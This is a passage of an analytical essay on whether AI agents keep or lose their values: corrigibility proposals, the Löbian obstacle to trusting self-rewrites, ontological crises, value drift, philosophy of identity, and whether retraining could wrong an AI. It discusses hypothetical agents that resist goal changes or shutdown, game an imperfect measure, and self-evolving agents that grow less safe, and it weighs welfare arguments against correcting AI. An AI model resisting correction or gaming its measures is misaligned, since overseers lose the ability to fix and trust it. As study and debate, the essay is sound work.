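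Pressing this kind of agent's off switch is therefore like telling the driver that the chocolate shop is closed. The owner changes the agent's belief, and it drops a plan that no longer serves its terminal value. By its current values it loses nothing and may gain a lot. But its terminal value stays the same, so the approach doesn't show that an outsider could replace that value without loss. If the owner tried to make the agent serve her neighbour's wishes instead of her own, it would have the usual reason to resist. Arbital makes the same point about attempts to change the rule that tells the agent how to learn its values. Hudson, whose corrigibility transformation works on almost any goal, also notes that the off-switch result depends on the agent already trying to maximise a human's utility, which is hard to arrange.

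People can also be unsure of their values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites John Dewey and James Tufts's 1936 distinction between weakness of will and uncertainty about how to reconcile one's values. Someone with the second problem needs reflection rather than willpower, and a friend's advice might help her as an owner's correction helps the machine. But the machine's design determines what counts as the right answer, while her values may never have been fully settled. If they weren't, her friend may be helping to form them, which would be closer to the reasoned revision of ends.

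### Making deference the terminal value

Agents that defer only to learn will stop deferring when they have nothing left to learn. Designers could instead try to build an agent that values deference for its own sake. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower certain people, called principals, to guide, correct and control them. Such a model might learn everything about what its principals want and still defer, because its goal is to keep them in control.

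The objective has to be overriding because a fixed bonus for deferring would work only when the stakes were low. Suppose a robot is certain its action is good, and gets 10 by acting or 9 by waiting for a person who errs one time in ten. A bonus of 2 for leaving the decision to her would make it wait. But if the action were worth 1,000, the robot would lose 100 by waiting, and the bonus would be far too small. Harms argues that competing goals give an AI reasons to resist shutdown, according to a summary of his October 2025 interview with Wilbin. He would remove those goals, so that the AI did useful work only because its principals wanted it done.

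*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes keeping the task as a separate goal but ranking it below safety goals, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh them. The proposal is based on a proof that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a certain class of problems, in which the agent can shut itself down or replace all its future rewards with a very large constant. The second option would tempt a hedonistic agent but not a realistic one.

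Some critics worry that an agent whose only goal was deference would do nothing. The usual reply is that carrying out its principals' requests is part of empowering them. The worry that training might give the agent the wrong goal is harder to answer. Harms thinks a small error might be recoverable, since a mostly correctable agent would let people fix the remaining faults. But an agent with a slightly wrong idea of what empowers its principals could have a reason to protect that idea. For example, if it thought people were empowered whenever they had many options, it might stop them from making a decision they couldn't reverse.

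In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen doubts that the approach would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early attempt. Harms said in 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal, so there is little evidence either way.

It is also unclear whether the principals could change the agent's deference to them. Suppose they ask it to start valuing paperclips for their own sake and never listen to them again. Obeying would permanently end their control, so an agent that judges the request by its current values and wants them to keep control throughout the future may refuse, even though refusing would overrule them now.

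## Whether an agent that rewrites itself can keep its values

An agent that wants to keep its terminal values may still lose them when it rewrites itself. The "realistic" agents that Everitt and colleagues studied never choose a harmful change to their goals, but in the model they know exactly what each change will do. An agent that designs a more capable version of itself can't know this, because if it could predict everything the new version would do, it would already be as capable.

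An agent that rewrites itself has to approve a design without knowing exactly what the new version will do. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky compares this to the position of the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. They couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win and would do so effectively. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is this kind of reasoning applied to an agent's own future versions.

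Most early work on the problem concerned agents that act only on formal proof. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's review of this work. They thought real machines were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. One part, which the agent doesn't fully trust, suggests an action and offers a proof that the action is at least as good as some default, such as doing nothing. The other part checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it takes the default. As long as everything it proves is true, this agent will never do worse than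 the default by its own standard.

Suppose the paperclip agent works this way and wants to build a faster successor with the same design and goal. It first has to prove that building it is at least as good as the default. It can't check the successor's future proofs one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. It could argue that the successor will either take the default or act on a proof that something else is at least as good, and that whatever the successor proves is true. But the successor uses the same proof system, so the agent would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

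Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

To see why, let P be any claim at all, such as "melting down the factory is safe", and suppose the system can prove that P is true if P is provable. Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that refers to itself and means "if S is provable, then P is true". The argument then has five steps:

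1. Suppose S is provable. Then the system can prove that P is true if S is provable, because that is what S means. It can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. Combining these, it can prove P.
2. So if S is provable, P is provable too. The system can follow step 1 for itself, so it can prove this.
3. By assumption, the system can prove that if P is provable, P is true. It can therefore prove that if S is provable, P is true.
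4. That sentence is S, so the system has now proved S.
5. Since S is provable, the system can prove P, as in step 1.

An agent that trusted its own proof system on every claim could therefore prove that melting down the factory is safe, and also that 0 = 1. A consistent system can't prove that its own proofs are reliable in general. It can prove this only for claims it can already prove, which doesn't help an agent that doesn't yet know what its successor will prove.

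Giving the agent this trust in its later proofs as an extra assumption would be dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have proof that the button will be pressed later, so it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that used standard mathematics, without the extra assumption, couldn't rely on its later proofs and would press the button immediately. The inability to rely on later proofs, which prevents an agent from approving good rewrites, therefore also protects it from this mistake.

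Fallenstein and Soares found that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, has the same problem. It can't prove that a successor with the same proof system is consistent. It also struggles to prove that any rewrite is better than staying as it is, because it can't rule out that its current proof system is inconsistent. If the system were inconsistent, the machine could "prove" anything and might happen to adopt the best possible plan, which no rewrite could beat.

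### Partial solutions and their costs

An agent can trust a proof system weaker than its own. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence in which T₀ is standard set theory, T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify an eighth in the same way.

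Fallenstein also found an endless sequence of systems in which each one can trust the next, so the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. Each system trusts the next only on claims that a computer could check step by step, such as the claim that the AI will not have destroyed the world by any given time. An agent that discounts the future can often compare two plans in this form too, because everything after a certain step can add only a limited amount to a plan's total value.

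*Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, points out that agents relying on an endless chain of trust have to rewrite themselves at every step, because they trust their successors but not exact copies of themselves. Suppose one of them proves a difficult theorem, runs out of memory and writes the theorem in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it can infer that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. Similarly, if it saw an exact copy of itself choose an action in the same situation, it couldn't save time by doing the same. One commenter thought the agent shouldn't imitate the copy anyway, because someone could then tell it that it was about to take some action, and it would conclude that the action was safe and take it. The list therefore specifies that the copy must have reached its decision independently.

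Agents that reason with probabilities may be able to avoid the obstacle. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch several new results. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not modify that self when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties would not want to change them over time, so they repeat like tiles on a floor.

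Their agents choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they would be in. In the main theorem, no action that modifies the agent has a higher expected utility than the best action that leaves it alone. Instead of modifying itself to respond in a particular way later, the agent could do something that looks the same from outside but leaves its program intact, and then choose its response when the time comes. It expects that response to be at least as good as the one it could force on itself, so it gains nothing from the modification.

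This result needs strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and the agent must not have trouble coordinating with itself. In an example of such trouble from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and it would do better to rewrite how it makes decisions. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that this assumption almost violates the principle that an agent can't predict its successor in detail.

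They hope to do better with logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016 for assigning probabilities to claims that an agent has not had time to work out. It produces beliefs that a bookmaker cannot easily exploit, and it can handle reasoning about oneself. However, the agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem if the agent is supposed to act on the commitments it would have made at the start. Demski and colleagues conjecture that additional conditions would solve this problem. Probability alone may not be enough, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system fell into the procrastination paradox.

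Another approach is to keep part of the checking fixed. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a program that can change the rules it runs by, but only if it supplies a proof that the change extends the old rules without altering existing results. A small, trusted program checks the proof. For example, the checker accepts a change that makes a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every result. The program can also change the criteria for accepting changes, but only if the new criteria pass a check one level up. The proof checker never changes, so the system never has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. This approach seems practical for properties that someone can state exactly, but nobody can yet state "cares about people" that way.

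The Löbian obstacle probably matters less for real machines than for these idealised ones. People rely on their memory and reasoning without proving them sound, and an agent could do the same if it accepted high confidence instead of proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It is also unclear how much Löb's theorem restricts a machine that can only find proofs up to a certain length. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how long a proof of a statement P might have to be when there is a short proof that P is true if provable. If it had to be enormously long, a limited machine might never find it. The obstacle shows only that an agent can't use proof to be certain about its successor, which could still have exactly the same goal.

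### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Even if an agent copied its goal perfectly, the goal could stop making sense when the agent's model of the world changed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. De Blanc calls this a crisis in the agent's ontology (its model of what exists), or an ontological crisis. The agent has to translate its goal into the new model before it can plan.

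His main example is an agent in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. Its utility function gives 1 for standing on the fourth square and 0 for standing anywhere else. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the old model, the fourth square was both the right-hand end and three steps from the left-hand end. Now these are different places, so there are two ways to translate the goal:

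| Square | Goal is the right-hand end | Goal is three steps from the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

An agent starting at the left end would take four steps under the first translation and three under the second. Each plan scores 1 by its own translation and 0 by the other. The agent's current values don't help it choose, because its utility function applies to a corridor that doesn't exist.

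De Blanc thinks the right-hand end is the more natural choice, and he proposes a method that selects it. The method looks for a way to match states in the two models so that their predictions of what each action will do and what the agent will see agree as closely as possible. In this example, the agent can see whether it is at the left-hand end, the right-hand end or neither. The best match from ten runs with random starting points paired the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one. The new middle square had about an even chance of corresponding to either old middle square.

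That even split would matter if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square instead. Under de Blanc's matching, the new second square would be worth 1 and the new third square about 0.5. The agent could once only achieve its goal or miss it, but now it could also half-achieve it, and it might settle for that if the third square were easier to reach.

The method also doesn't account for why the designers wanted the agent to stand at a particular place. If they chose the fourth square because there was a power socket three steps from the left-hand door, sending the agent to the right-hand end would be a mistake. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. An agent could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only what it sensed, since its possible sensations don't change with its theories. But it might then manipulate its sensors,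 much as the chess agent might hack its program to reward lost games.

This gives an outsider another way to influence what an agent pursues. If he teaches the agent a better theory and suggests how to translate its goal into the theory's terms, he may redirect its behaviour completely. The agent might have no grounds for saying its terminal value had changed, since the old value gave no reason to prefer one translation over another.

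### Small errors over many rewrites

Value drift is a change of values that nobody chose. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of altering an agent's goal, and nothing ever corrects the errors, the chance that the goal survives 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 1,000 rewrites, it is about 0.004%. To have a 99% chance of keeping its goal through 100 rewrites, the agent would need to reduce the risk from each one to about 1 in 10,000.

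Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that digital technology makes it possible to correct drift in values. Advanced AI could preserve a detailed specification of someone's values, and institutions run by AI could pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Computers can copy information exactly, store it in many places and compare the copies to find errors. An institution could also reset AI systems that had begun to drift.

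Suppose the paperclip agent stores several copies of its goal, and each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted during a rewrite. After every rewrite, the agent compares the copies and sets them all to the majority version.

| Copies | Chance that most are corrupted in one rewrite | Chance that the goal survives 100 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% |

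A few extra copies therefore make the goal much more likely to survive, as long as their errors are independent. If each rewrite also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a fault into every copy at once, the goal's chance of surviving 100 rewrites would be at most about 90%, however many copies the agent kept.

Finnveden and colleagues make a strong case that information about values could last. Ensuring that later systems interpret it correctly is harder. The agent in the corridor could keep a perfect record of its original utility function and still not know where to stand. An institution could consult a stored copy of the original mind, but that mind might have to learn the new theory before it could answer, and learning the theory might change its values.

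Error correction works best when an agent stores its goal separately from the rest of its program. If its values are spread throughout a neural network, restoring the old network would remove useful learning along with the drift in its values. To keep that learning, the agent would have to decide which differences between the old and new versions were errors.

Learning can also make an agent harder to correct without changing anything that looks like a goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent that keeps expanding the range of rules it can learn may reach a point where a limited number of corrections no longer generalises. Suppose people give an agent 20 corrections. If it can represent only a few rules, only one may fit them all. If it has rewritten itself to represent millions, thousands may fit all 20 but give different results in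 the next case.

An agent's results can also get worse while its goal stays the same. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result in which the true score falls because the agent relies on an imperfect measure of its objective. For example, the paperclip agent might approve any rewrite that raised the number on a factory counter, including one that made the counter register each clip twice. If that rewrite also slowed production, the agent would make fewer paperclips but still value them. Someone who saw only the falling output might mistake this for value drift.

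### Systems that already revise themselves

Researchers have begun to test AI systems that revise their own memory, tools or weights (the numerical settings a model learns in training). In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested such agents and found that they could become less safe even when built on one of the best large language models available. For example, agents became less safe after accumulating memories of earlier tasks, and some introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools.

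The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a study by Sahoo and colleagues (2026) in which measures related to alignment shifted over a limited sequence of updates. It also cites evidence from Zhang and colleagues (2026) that automated measures can lose their validity as they evolve alongside the system. This makes such shifts harder to detect, since a system could keep passing a test that no longer measured what its designers cared about.

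These studies show that safe behaviour doesn't automatically persist, but not that the systems' terminal values changed. An agent that fills its memory with notes about successful shortcuts might take more risks because it now expects them to work, just as the driver changed her plans when she heard about the shop. Researchers could test this by deleting the notes. If the agent went back to its earlier behaviour, its terminal values had probably stayed the same. Changes to the weights are harder to interpret, because the same numbers may encode both what a model knows and what it pursues.

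The survey leaves open what happens over longer sequences of rewrites, especially when a system also revises the process that selects its next revision. One change could then relax the standard for all later ones. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing the agent's goal, and halfway through 100 rewrites such a change raises that chance to 5%. The chance that the goal survives all 100 would fall from 37% to about 5%.

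## Whether a mind loses more than its old goals: identity, authorship and consent

A mother could refuse to stop loving her son even if an outsider guaranteed his happiness, because she wants to be someone who loves him. The paperclip agent has no such wish, so it will always give up its goal in exchange for enough paperclips. People seem to have more at stake than getting what they currently value, but it is hard to say what the extra loss is, or whether anyone still suffers it once the change is complete.

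### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of the mother's kind of wish in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He compared two drug addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The other never considers which of his desires he would like to act on. Frankfurt called the second man a wanton. The first has what he called a second-order volition, which means he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. A second-order desire can also be a wish to have a desire without acting on it. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving so that he can understand his patients.

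If a surgeon could remove the craving, the unwilling addict would get what he wanted. The wanton might complain about missing out on the drug, but he would have no opinion about the kind of person the operation would make him. The paperclip agent is a wanton too, since Frankfurt allowed that a wanton can be very good at reasoning about means. An outsider who wants to change its goal has only its first-order desires to satisfy.

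Frankfurt later distinguished wanting something from caring about it. In his example from *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), a person with an idle wish to flick away a crumb wouldn't mind if the wish vanished. Someone who cares about a thing also wants to go on wanting it, and will try to revive the desire if it fades. Love is a kind of caring whose object can't be replaced, so a mother who loves her son would not be satisfied with a different child who did equally well.

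Frankfurt also thought that some choices are unthinkable for a person. She could carry them out, and may even believe that she should, but she can't bring herself to do it. Hume had claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agreed that this preference involves no mistake in logic, but thought that anyone who even had to deliberate about the choice would have something wrong with his will. Similarly, someone who loves wholeheartedly can't deliberately try to stop. She may know of steps that would make her love fade, but she would have no motive to take them.

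Frankfurt's account describes the mother better than assigning a value to her love does. A utility function could reproduce her refusal by giving her love a value that nothing else could outweigh, but on his account her refusal doesn't come from a calculation. Still, finding a change unthinkable doesn't show that it would be bad for her. A man may find it unthinkable to let his daughter marry outside his religion, and later be glad that he changed his mind. Frankfurt also conceded that people are often ambivalent, and that love comes and goes over a lifetime.

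He held that love needs no reasons and "can have anything as its cause". If so, a love that someone implanted in the mother last night would bind her as tightly as one that had grown for twenty years.

### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case in which the cause does seem to matter. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, describes it and argues against Mele's conclusion. Beth is a philosopher whose dean wishes she were as productive as Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. When Beth reflects on her new preferences, she wholeheartedly supports a life devoted to philosophy. Both women now have values that are "practically unsheddable", meaning that they can't get rid of them given their psychology and the way the world is. But Ann developed hers herself, while the dean chose Beth's, so Mele concludes that Ann governs her own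 life and Beth only appears to.

Frankfurt's theory can't distinguish the two women, because it depends only on whether a person's desires fit together now. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza object that brainwashers could install the second-order desires along with the rest. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He held that people become responsible for their characters by identifying with them, even if they had no part in producing them.

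Talbert reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether a person acts on considerations that she treats as reasons. Beth does, unlike someone who has a brute urge to turn on every radio she sees but no interest in hearing anything. If Beth's new ambition led her to injure Ann to hold up Ann's research, the act would express Beth's contempt, and Ann could reasonably blame her. If Beth were treated as blameless, Ann would have to see her injury as though a wild animal had mauled her. It would also be odd if Beth could live for ten years without deserving any praise or blame. Children grow into responsibility, but Beth already has an adult's understanding, so it is unclear what would still have to develop.

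This is a persuasive account of blame, but it doesn't settle whether Beth has lost anything. Suppose the dean confesses a year later, and a court could order doctors to restore her old values. Beth would refuse, because she would judge the restoration by the values he gave her. Forcing it on her would repeat what the dean did, but leaving her alone would let him keep the result he wanted.

Ann and Beth differ in their histories. There was once a woman with other plans, and the dean ended those plans without asking her. Her complaint against him still stands, even though he also removed her wish to make it. Measuring losses only by present values seems too lenient on the dean. It implies that there is no longer any loss to repair, so he could erase any wrong by doing it thoroughly enough. More plausibly, he wronged Beth, and reversing the change now would wrong her again.

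Some would go further and say that the earlier Beth did not survive. Talbert leaves this open because Ann can blame the person in front of her, whoever that is. Whether the earlier Beth survived would matter if Ann wanted to collect a debt that Beth owed her before the brainwashing.

### What people count as the same person

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin's *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their own abilities and emotions. Participants rated how fundamental 19 traits were to personal identity. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the order, from reflexes and rote memory at the bottom to empathy and kindness at the top. People were much more reluctant to take a drug for a trait they considered fundamental, and the reason they gave most often was a worry about authenticity.

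Most people would presumably agree that the world needs more kindness, so their reluctance is hard to explain by the bad effects of becoming kinder. They may object to the pill itself, and someone who refuses a kindness pill might still try to become kinder by other means. A post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) criticises writers who took the study to show that few people want more empathy, when it asked only about drugs.

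The reluctance also depended on wording. When Riis and colleagues showed people advertisements that presented a drug as enabling their fundamental self, instead of enhancing it, interest in changing fundamental traits rose and the preference for changing minor ones disappeared. An outsider could therefore make a person more likely to consent by describing the same drug differently.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked people directly about identity in five experiments. In one kind of question, participants judged whether Jim was still the same person after an accident left him unable to remember anything from before it, though he otherwise thought and acted as he had. Other versions changed a different trait. The first experiment used a brain transplant in which the patient loses one mental faculty, according to *Moral Enhancement Can Kill*. Across the experiments,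 changes to moral traits such as honesty and empathy affected these judgments most. Memory mattered a fair amount, especially memory of emotional events and of one's own life, while perception mattered about as little as purely physical traits.

People also judged that changes in moral traits altered identity more than changes in preferences and desires did. This suggests they don't treat all terminal values alike. They would probably say the driver is the same person after she loses her taste for chocolate, but they might doubt that the mother is the same person after she loses her love for her son.

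*Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change, whether for better or worse, reduces people's sense that someone is the same person more than memory loss does. It also reports that this effect is weaker, or absent, among people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy. By this standard, Scrooge's reform changed who he was more than amnesia would have, though few people would think he should have stayed a miser.

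Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that such studies confuse identity with similarity, as *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* explains. Someone who says "he's a different person since the accident" may mean only that he has changed a great deal, and she would still expect him to repay her loan. The Association for Psychological Science's *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass* describes a study in which Strohminger and Nichols moved from imaginary cases to real patients with neurodegenerative diseases. This makes the finding more realistic, but relatives who say that they have lost someone could also mean only that the person has changed a great deal. The studies show fairly clearly which changes people find most disturbing, but they can't show whether the same person still exists after those changes.

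People may also misjudge how stable their values are. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion* (2013). At every age, people expected their personalities, values and tastes to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said theirs had changed over the last ten. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, but only $80 for a concert next week by their favourite band from ten years ago.

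Critics point out that people may exaggerate how much they have changed, which would produce the same gap even if their predictions were accurate. Quoidbach and colleagues checked the personality results against a survey that had tested the same people about a decade apart, but they had no similar check for values. If the effect is real, a person who insists on keeping her present values for life may be protecting values she would have lost anyway. That weakens her prediction about herself more than her complaint against anyone who changes her on purpose, just as murder is wrong even though everyone eventually dies.

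### Values that depend on an electrode

Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send current into a chosen part of the brain, can alter what a patient wants. Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys (2014) described a 59-year-old man they had treated for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch pop for years. Some months after the operation he heard a Johnny Cash song, and from then on he played almost nothing else. When his stimulator ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

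He was happy with his new taste, and it did him no harm. Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a far more serious Dutch case in 2004. Stimulation allowed a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease to move, but made him manic. Without it he was calm and bedridden. His doctors thought he was competent to decide only when the stimulator was off, so they asked him then. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. This meant he didn't make the decision under the influence of the stimulation. Nobody could do the same for Beth, because she no longer had her old values.

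Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 patients with Parkinson's disease before and after the operation, and 19 said they felt unfamiliar to themselves afterwards. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues have argued that claims about personality change rest on thin evidence. The studies are small, striking cases attract attention, and the disease and its drugs can also change people. The cases show that a physical intervention can change what someone wants without giving them a reason, but not how often this happens.

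### Legitimate and illegitimate change

If history matters, we need a way to tell a good history from a bad one. Ammann, who works on AI safety, proposes one in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, which is mainly about AI systems changing people's values. Her notion of legitimacy depends on how a value changes, not on whether the new value is good.

Ammann compares people who end up loving jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts for weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Ammann notes that Daniel, unlike Elsa, directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Finley is harder to classify. An online recommendation system keeps showing Finley videos about jazz until Finley becomes obsessed with it. Nobody uses force, but Finley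 never set out to love jazz, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing.

The two criteria give different answers in several familiar cases:

| Process | Did the person direct it? | Could she stop or redirect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A child's schooling | hardly | hardly |
| Listening to an argument | yes | yes |
| Taking up smoking | at first | less and less |
| A secret overnight edit | no | no |
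| An edit she asked for | yes | only if she can reverse it and still wants to |

Argument meets these criteria most easily. People can't simply decide to remain unconvinced by a good argument, but it changes them through their own judgement of whether it is good. Addiction shows why the second criterion is needed, since many smokers chose their first cigarette freely and later found they couldn't stop.

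Education is the most awkward case for Ammann, and she plans to test her account on it. A six-year-old doesn't choose to go to school and can't leave, yet few people think that learning to value fairness there is illegitimate. Perhaps schooling is acceptable because it leaves children better able to question their values later. That would explain what is wrong with a school that teaches children never to doubt it. But it also changes the test, because the legitimacy of the process would now depend on the kind of mind it produces.

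When someone's values are edited directly, the option to reverse the change may not protect her. Suppose a woman asks a surgeon to make her more ambitious, and he promises to undo the change whenever she likes. If the operation also removes whatever would have made her want to undo it, she is no freer than Beth. A fair arrangement would have to protect her ability to reconsider, or let someone else consult her old values, as the Dutch doctors did.

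One reader suggested to Ammann that some changes could be acceptable even though nobody could interrupt them, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. She saw the appeal but preferred to keep the stricter test. That test would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful unless people could back out, so it would rule out some changes that most people might welcome. She accepts this because she thinks giving up the test would risk much worse outcomes.

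### Whether rewriting an AI's values could wrong it

Developers change the values of AI models by retraining them. By Ammann's criteria, most of this retraining looks like Beth's case, because the model doesn't direct the process and can't stop it. Whether this wrongs the model depends first on whether the model has moral status.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024), Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to both keep those systems aligned with human aims and treat them well. They argue that much of what developers would do for safety would be seriously wrong if they did it to a person. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims are more moderate in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025). They find a "moderately strong" tension and recommend looking first for measures that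 serve both aims. They include alteration among the safety measures that would raise ethical questions, alongside constraint, deception and surveillance.

The simplest reply is that present systems may have no interests, in which case changing their goals wrongs nobody, just as resetting a thermostat wrongs nobody. This may well be correct, but it depends on what interests require. If they require consciousness, a system that pursues goals without being conscious has none, and changing its goals doesn't harm it. If having desires is enough, a machine could lose something without feeling anything. Frankfurt's distinction would then matter too, since a wanton machine could lose only what it wanted, while one with desires about its own desires could also be made into something it didn't want to be. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness or desire in such systems, so the reply gives a reason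 to doubt that changing their goals wrongs them, but doesn't rule it out.

Another reply is that initial training can't override a model's values, because the model has none before it. This makes initial training more like upbringing than brainwashing, though it doesn't excuse later retraining. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks such an upbringing can still be wrong. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), he considers AI systems with moral standing similar to that of humans. He argues that persons with proper self-respect would be ready to reject other people's values if oppressed badly enough. He concludes that it would be wrong to design a class of persons who were delighted to serve, even if they all got exactly what they wanted.

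Schwitzgebel's argument applies to the indifferent and deferential agents that safety researchers have proposed, if such agents were ever persons. Defenders of those designs can answer that a machine needn't want independence just because people do, and that a desire to help isn't degrading. They can also point out that nobody can yet check whether a machine's values are good, so building one that insists on its own values would be reckless. Schwitzgebel could accept this last point and conclude that people should not yet build machines that are persons.

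Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development, and to put this above its broader ethical judgement. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in what it finds wrong, but it should not resist correction by lying, sabotage or escape. Anthropic asks for this because training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. The company wants this priority to hold even if Claude is not persuaded by the reasoning. In that respect the priority resembles a terminal value, although Anthropic also hopes that Claude will agree with the reasons.

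The constitution says that Anthropic is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status, and that accepting correction could have drawbacks, which Anthropic hopes are small and has decided to accept. Anthropic also apologises in it to any models that its mistakes have already harmed or wronged. Even so, if Claude has interests and good values, a policy of accepting correction could require it to accept a change for the worse.

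### Consent by design

Asking the system for permission may not be an adequate remedy, because a designer can build a machine that agrees to new values. Douglas Adams imagined a similar case in a comic novel, where a restaurant serves an animal bred to want to be eaten and to say so clearly. The animal's consent is sincere, but most readers still find the meal disturbing.

Human cases suggest that sincere agreement isn't always enough. In *Unlearning Agency*, Metz discusses members of the Heaven's Gate cult, several of whom volunteered for castration in keeping with their beliefs. They said they wanted this, but Metz argues that the cult had undermined their sense of self and their competence as agents. That explanation doesn't easily apply to a machine, which may never have had another self for its designers to undermine.

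A system's agreement to a change is evidence that the change is good only if the system is more likely to agree to good changes than to bad ones. Suppose that a proposed change is as likely to be bad for a system as good for it. If the system would agree to a good change 90% of the time and to a bad one 20% of the time, its agreement raises the chance that the change is good from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If its designers have trained it to agree to everything, the chance stays at 50%. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that training shapes Claude's endorsement of the document, and says it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. A model's statements about being changed are therefore weak evidence of what it would lose.

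Besides supplying evidence, consent gives a person authority over what happens to her. The origin of a machine's values can't be enough to deprive it of that authority, since people don't choose their genes or upbringing either, and if Frankfurt and Talbert are right, values can belong to an agent whatever produced them. The worry about designed consent is that whoever designs it benefits from it and decides the answer in advance. The dean chose Beth's values because he wanted the work she would do, and he planned her later contentment too. A company that trains a model to accept retraining is in the same position. The company could partly address this by asking the model before training it on the question, keeping earlier versions to consult, and letting outsiders see the refusals. These steps would make a refusal possible, but the company would still have to decide whether to honour it.

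## How far the values of AI models can be rewritten in practice

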